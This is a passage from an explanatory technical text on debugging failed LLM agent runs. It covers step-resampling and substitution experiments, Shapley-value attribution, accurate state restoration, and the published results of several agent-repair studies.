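If the agent writes the poor query 90% of the time, the 45-point effect shrinks to 4.5 points. Measuring that with the same relative precision would take nearly 80 times as many continuations. A developer can avoid this dilution by using only the new attempts that differ in meaning from the original. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) makes this kind of comparison by resampling sentences in a model's written reasoning. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that this setting has no environment to restore.

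Substitution measures the full effect, but the replacement must not reveal the answer. If a model can see the correct answer when it writes a "better query", it may include part of that answer in the query. Taking the replacement from a successful run is safer, and also guarantees that the replacement is something the agent sometimes does unprompted.

Correcting the log changes what the agent reads but not the environment. If the agent deleted a file by mistake and the developer edits the deletion out of the log, the file is still missing, and the agent is in a situation that could never have arisen. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore separate the effect of what the agent sees from the total effect of the mistake. To measure the total effect, the developer has to go back to a point before the deletion or correct both the log and the files.

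An edited record can also differ in ways the developer didn't intend. Removing a long error message shortens the context, which might help by itself, so a fair comparison needs to replace the message with harmless text of the same length. The apparent source of a statement can matter too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite experiments in which researchers moved wrong claims, with the wording unchanged, from the model's own reasoning to a message from a user, tool or memory. The model then explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often.

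### Separating early steps from later ones

Resampling a step also lets the agent choose all its later steps again, which can make harmless early steps look responsible for the failure. Suppose an agent failed because it edited the wrong file at step 6. It does this 70% of the time, and nothing else affects the outcome. Resampling step 6 gives a 30% success rate, but so does resampling step 2, because the agent then chooses a file again at step 6. Resampling step 7 gives 0%, since the wrong edit is already in place.

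Shah handles this by blaming the latest step at which resampling still has a statistically clear effect, which here is step 6. But the answer can depend on the number of continuations. If resampling step 8 rescued 5% of runs, 20 continuations would probably be too few to detect the effect, but several hundred would be enough, and the blame would move to step 8.

Comparing the success rate when a step is resampled with the rate when that step is kept avoids the problem. The success rate is 30% whether step 2 is kept or resampled, because the agent still chooses a file at step 6. Keeping step 6 lowers the rate to 0%, compared with 30% when the agent chooses again.

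#### Two steps that cause failure together

Testing one step at a time gives misleading results when two steps do harm only in combination, as with the agent that saved its draft in a temporary folder and then cleared the folder. Shah divides responsibility between steps using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each step's contribution over every possible order of adding the steps.

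In one of Shah's tests, an artificial model fails only if two steps both go wrong. The published figures fit each step going wrong 30% of the time when resampled. The model then fails 9% of the time if both steps are resampled, 30% if one recorded mistake stays in place, and 100% if both mistakes stay. Keeping the first mistake adds 21 points when the second step is resampled and 70 points when the second mistake stays, an average of 45.5 points. The same calculation gives the second step 45.5 points, and the two shares add up to the full 91-point rise from 9% to 100%. Shah's estimates were close, at 44 and 45 points, and the estimate for an irrelevant third step was about zero.

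Shah validated the method only on artificial models like this one. Real agents are also harder to test this way, because a recorded step may make no sense after an earlier step changes. For example, if the agent opens a different page, the button clicked in the recording may not be there.

A run can contain two mistakes that are each enough to ruin it. Correcting only one leaves the other, so each looks harmless when tested alone. If the run keeps failing whichever step the developer replaces, replacing the two most suspect steps together is worth trying.

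### Ranking first, then testing

Testing every step of a 40-step run, with 20 continuations kept and 20 replaced for each, takes 1,600 continuations. Testing only the five highest-ranked steps takes 200. (If the developer only resamples, keeping step 6 is the same as resampling step 7, so one group of continuations can serve both comparisons and all 40 steps take about 800.)

A shorter list also makes each result easier to interpret, because the Bonferroni threshold is less strict with fewer tests. The split of 3 and 12 successes has a one-sided p-value of 0.004, which is below the threshold of 0.01 for five tests but well above the 0.00125 needed for 40.

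*Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging* (Fariha, Nath and Meliou, 2020) describes a method that follows the same order, ranking and then testing, for programs that fail intermittently. It finds conditions strongly associated with failure, then changes them in new executions to see which ones cause the failure. It can change several conditions at once to save time. Changing several steps at once is harder with agents, because replacing an early step changes what the agent does later, and the other suspected steps may never occur.

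The ranking describes a step type across many runs, while continuations from one failed run show what the step did in that run. A poor query may cause failure when the agent has little time left but be harmless at the start. The developer can spread the continuations over several failed runs, such as four runs with five continuations that keep the step and five that replace it in each, and check whether the effect has the same direction in all of them. The developer can also run the test in reverse by putting the suspected step into a successful run, much as *Who&When Pro* injects errors.

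### What published tests have found

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested suspected mistakes in Magentic-One and in a maths system built with AG2. A language model splits each failed run wherever the agents made a new plan, proposes a mistake in each part, and edits the lead agent's plan or instructions at that point. The system then resumes from a saved state three times for each edit. Success rates were 17.6% on two sets of web tasks from Who&When, 27.5% on GAIA's easiest level and 49.0% on GSMPlus.

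*DoVer* distinguishes suspicions that were wrong from those that were never tested. It counts a suspicion as validated if at least two of the three continuations succeed, and as refuted if the agents carried out the edit but made little progress. Of 234 edits on the web tasks, 49 were validated, 16 partially validated and 46 refuted. The other 123 were inconclusive, mostly because the agents did not carry out the edit. In one case, the edit told the web agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down a single page. After Ma and colleagues added the tool and improved how the agent handled PDFs, edits to the lead agent's messages solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

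The main experiments did not include a control group that resumed from the same point without an edit. If unedited continuations succeed 42.1% of the time, as in Huang and colleagues' GSMPlus runs, an edit with no effect still has a 38% chance of at least two successes in three runs. Much of the 49.0% on GSMPlus could therefore be luck, although the two studies used different failures. Luck is less likely to explain the web results, because only 2.7% of failed Magentic-One runs on GAIA succeeded when Huang and colleagues continued them with the mistake kept.

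Luck is a greater concern if one success is enough to count a step as responsible. In *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026), a model writes three corrections for each step of a failed run, and the step counts as responsible if any of the three leads to success. Suppose each continuation of a ten-step run had a 5% chance of succeeding whatever the correction. There would then be a 79% chance that at least one of the 30 attempts succeeded, and a harmless step would count as responsible.

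*CausalFlow* reports repairs for 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%), but many of the corrected runs were never carried out. On the two benchmarks that require web searches, a language model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed. The model that wrote the corrections was also shown the right answer and told not to use it directly. When Bonagiri and colleagues removed the answer, the repair rate on SealQA Hard, one of the two search benchmarks, fell by 21 percentage points. The full method repaired only 21.9% of failures there, so the answer may account for nearly all of those repairs.

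In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), Luan, Yu and colleagues compared targeted repairs with trying again. They collected 536 failures from three multi-agent systems on web tasks. Their software restarts a system, feeds it the recorded model and tool responses up to a chosen point, and then lets it continue live. Replays reproduced the original failure 80.78% of the time, compared with 67.97% for runs started from scratch, even though the model's temperature was 0 throughout.

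One targeted repair at a suspicious step fixed 20.15% of the failures, while the best method that reran the whole task fixed 6.90%, even with three attempts. This suggests that the repairs did more than give the system another chance, but the two methods differ both in where they restart and in the advice the agents receive. A fairer baseline restarts from the same point without the advice. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) includes such a baseline. It rolls each of 55 failed runs back to the same checkpoint for every treatment and repeats each treatment three times.

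*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) diagnoses a step, replays the run with a correction for that diagnosis, and uses any change in outcome to refine its answer. It located errors more accurately than the alternatives tested with the same model on four benchmarks. However, even a correction with no useful content might help by prompting the agent to be more careful. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that *REFLECT* also tested placebo messages and corrections at the wrong step. These are the right controls, but they ran at temperature 0.2 while the real corrections ran at 0, so temperature could account for some of the difference in outcomes.

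### Restoring the state accurately

These comparisons assume that the restored state matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp checked this in a simulated environment whose tools fail at random. They saved 24 states partway through runs and replaced the language model with a fixed script, so that only the environment could cause a difference.

The restored copies of each state were identical byte for byte, and when five copies continued, they agreed with one another in all 24 states. But they differed from the original run in nine states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The environment took its random numbers from a fixed sequence, and the snapshot didn't record the run's position in it, so every copy resumed from the same wrong position. Once the researchers saved and restored the correct position, the copies matched the original run in all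 24 states.

A developer therefore needs to compare restored copies with an independent reference, not just with each other. This could be the original run or a state rebuilt by repeating the recorded actions from the start, which also matched in all 24 states. Checking the final grade would not have exposed the problem either, because the script retried failed tools until they worked and the grade never differed. No one has yet measured how much such errors affect agents run by language models.

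A snapshot can't unsend an email or restore yesterday's version of a live website, so Shah uses only simulated tools. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) adds that current testing frameworks offer little support for recording or controlling the random parts of a run.

#### Exact replay or matching distributions

How accurately the run must be restored depends on the claim. Showing that a particular run would have succeeded with a better query and the same luck everywhere else requires exact replay, with the same random numbers for the tools and the model. The test with 20 continuations in each group measures whether a better query raises the success rate from this point, so restored continuations need only behave like the original on average.

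Hosted models often can't be replayed exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated identical requests to one hosted model with the same seed (the starting value for its random choices), and none of four comparable pairs of calls matched. A server they controlled reproduced all 34 of its calls.

If all 20 continuations in a comparison of success rates restart the environment with the same seed, they may all run into the same tool failures. The attempts are then not independent, and the usual confidence interval will be too narrow. Each continuation within a group should use a different seed, though the two groups can share the same list of seeds.

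#### A proposed reporting standard

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who says an agent failed because of something in its history should report two things. The first is evidence from continuations in which that thing was removed, replaced or attributed to another source, or from an estimation method already validated against such tests. The second is a measured comparison between original runs and restored runs with nothing edited, using a margin of error fixed in advance. They found no existing agent method that reports this comparison.

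Meeting the standard could take thousands of continuations. Their own design, which they have not run, uses 288 saved states with three continuations for each version of the history. Comparing two versions would take 1,728 continuations, and all eight planned versions would take 6,912. Even then, the design could reliably detect only differences of at least about 8 to 10 percentage points.

Checking the restoration by comparing success rates takes many continuations for a single step too. If the true rates are equal and near 50%, an 80% chance of showing that they differ by less than 10 points requires about 430 continuations in each group. A scripted check like the one on the 24 states takes much less compute because it needs no model calls. It can't prove that the restoration is complete, but it would have caught the random-number error.

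### Testing advice on the whole task

A developer who can't restore states can compare runs, turn the differences into written advice, and rerun the whole task with that advice. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues did this in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), using OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. A language model compared failed and successful runs of each task and wrote a list of things to do, a list of things to avoid and a plan. The agent then attempted the task again with this advice, which was revised in a second round. The agent received no advice on tasks where every run had succeeded.

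| Model | Success rate: before, round 1, round 2 | Tasks solved in all three runs: before, round 1, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.1%, 71.0%, 72.5% | 57.6%, 61.8%, 65.1% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 55.5%, 56.7%, 56.3% | 38.2%, 43.5%, 42.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1%, 71.3%, 73.0% | 67.3%, 63.2%, 66.2% |

The gains were modest, and the first round made Claude significantly worse. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect that Claude often solves tasks by writing code, whose effects are hard to see in the descriptions of screen changes used to produce the advice. They labeled the runs with the benchmark's true outcomes, so advice based on less reliable labels might do worse.

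If the advice covers a whole plan, the developer can't tell which step mattered. To test the poor query, the developer could add one sentence, such as "include the paper's title in your search", and leave everything else unchanged. The developer should compare the results with new runs without the advice, not the old runs that led to it, because an agent will often do better the next time on a task chosen for its many failures, even without advice. The same 20 runs without advice can serve as the baseline for five separate suggestions, so testing all five with 20 runs each takes 120 full runs.

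The developer should then count how often the poor query still occurs. If the agent ignored the advice and kept making it, an unchanged success rate is no evidence that the query is harmless.
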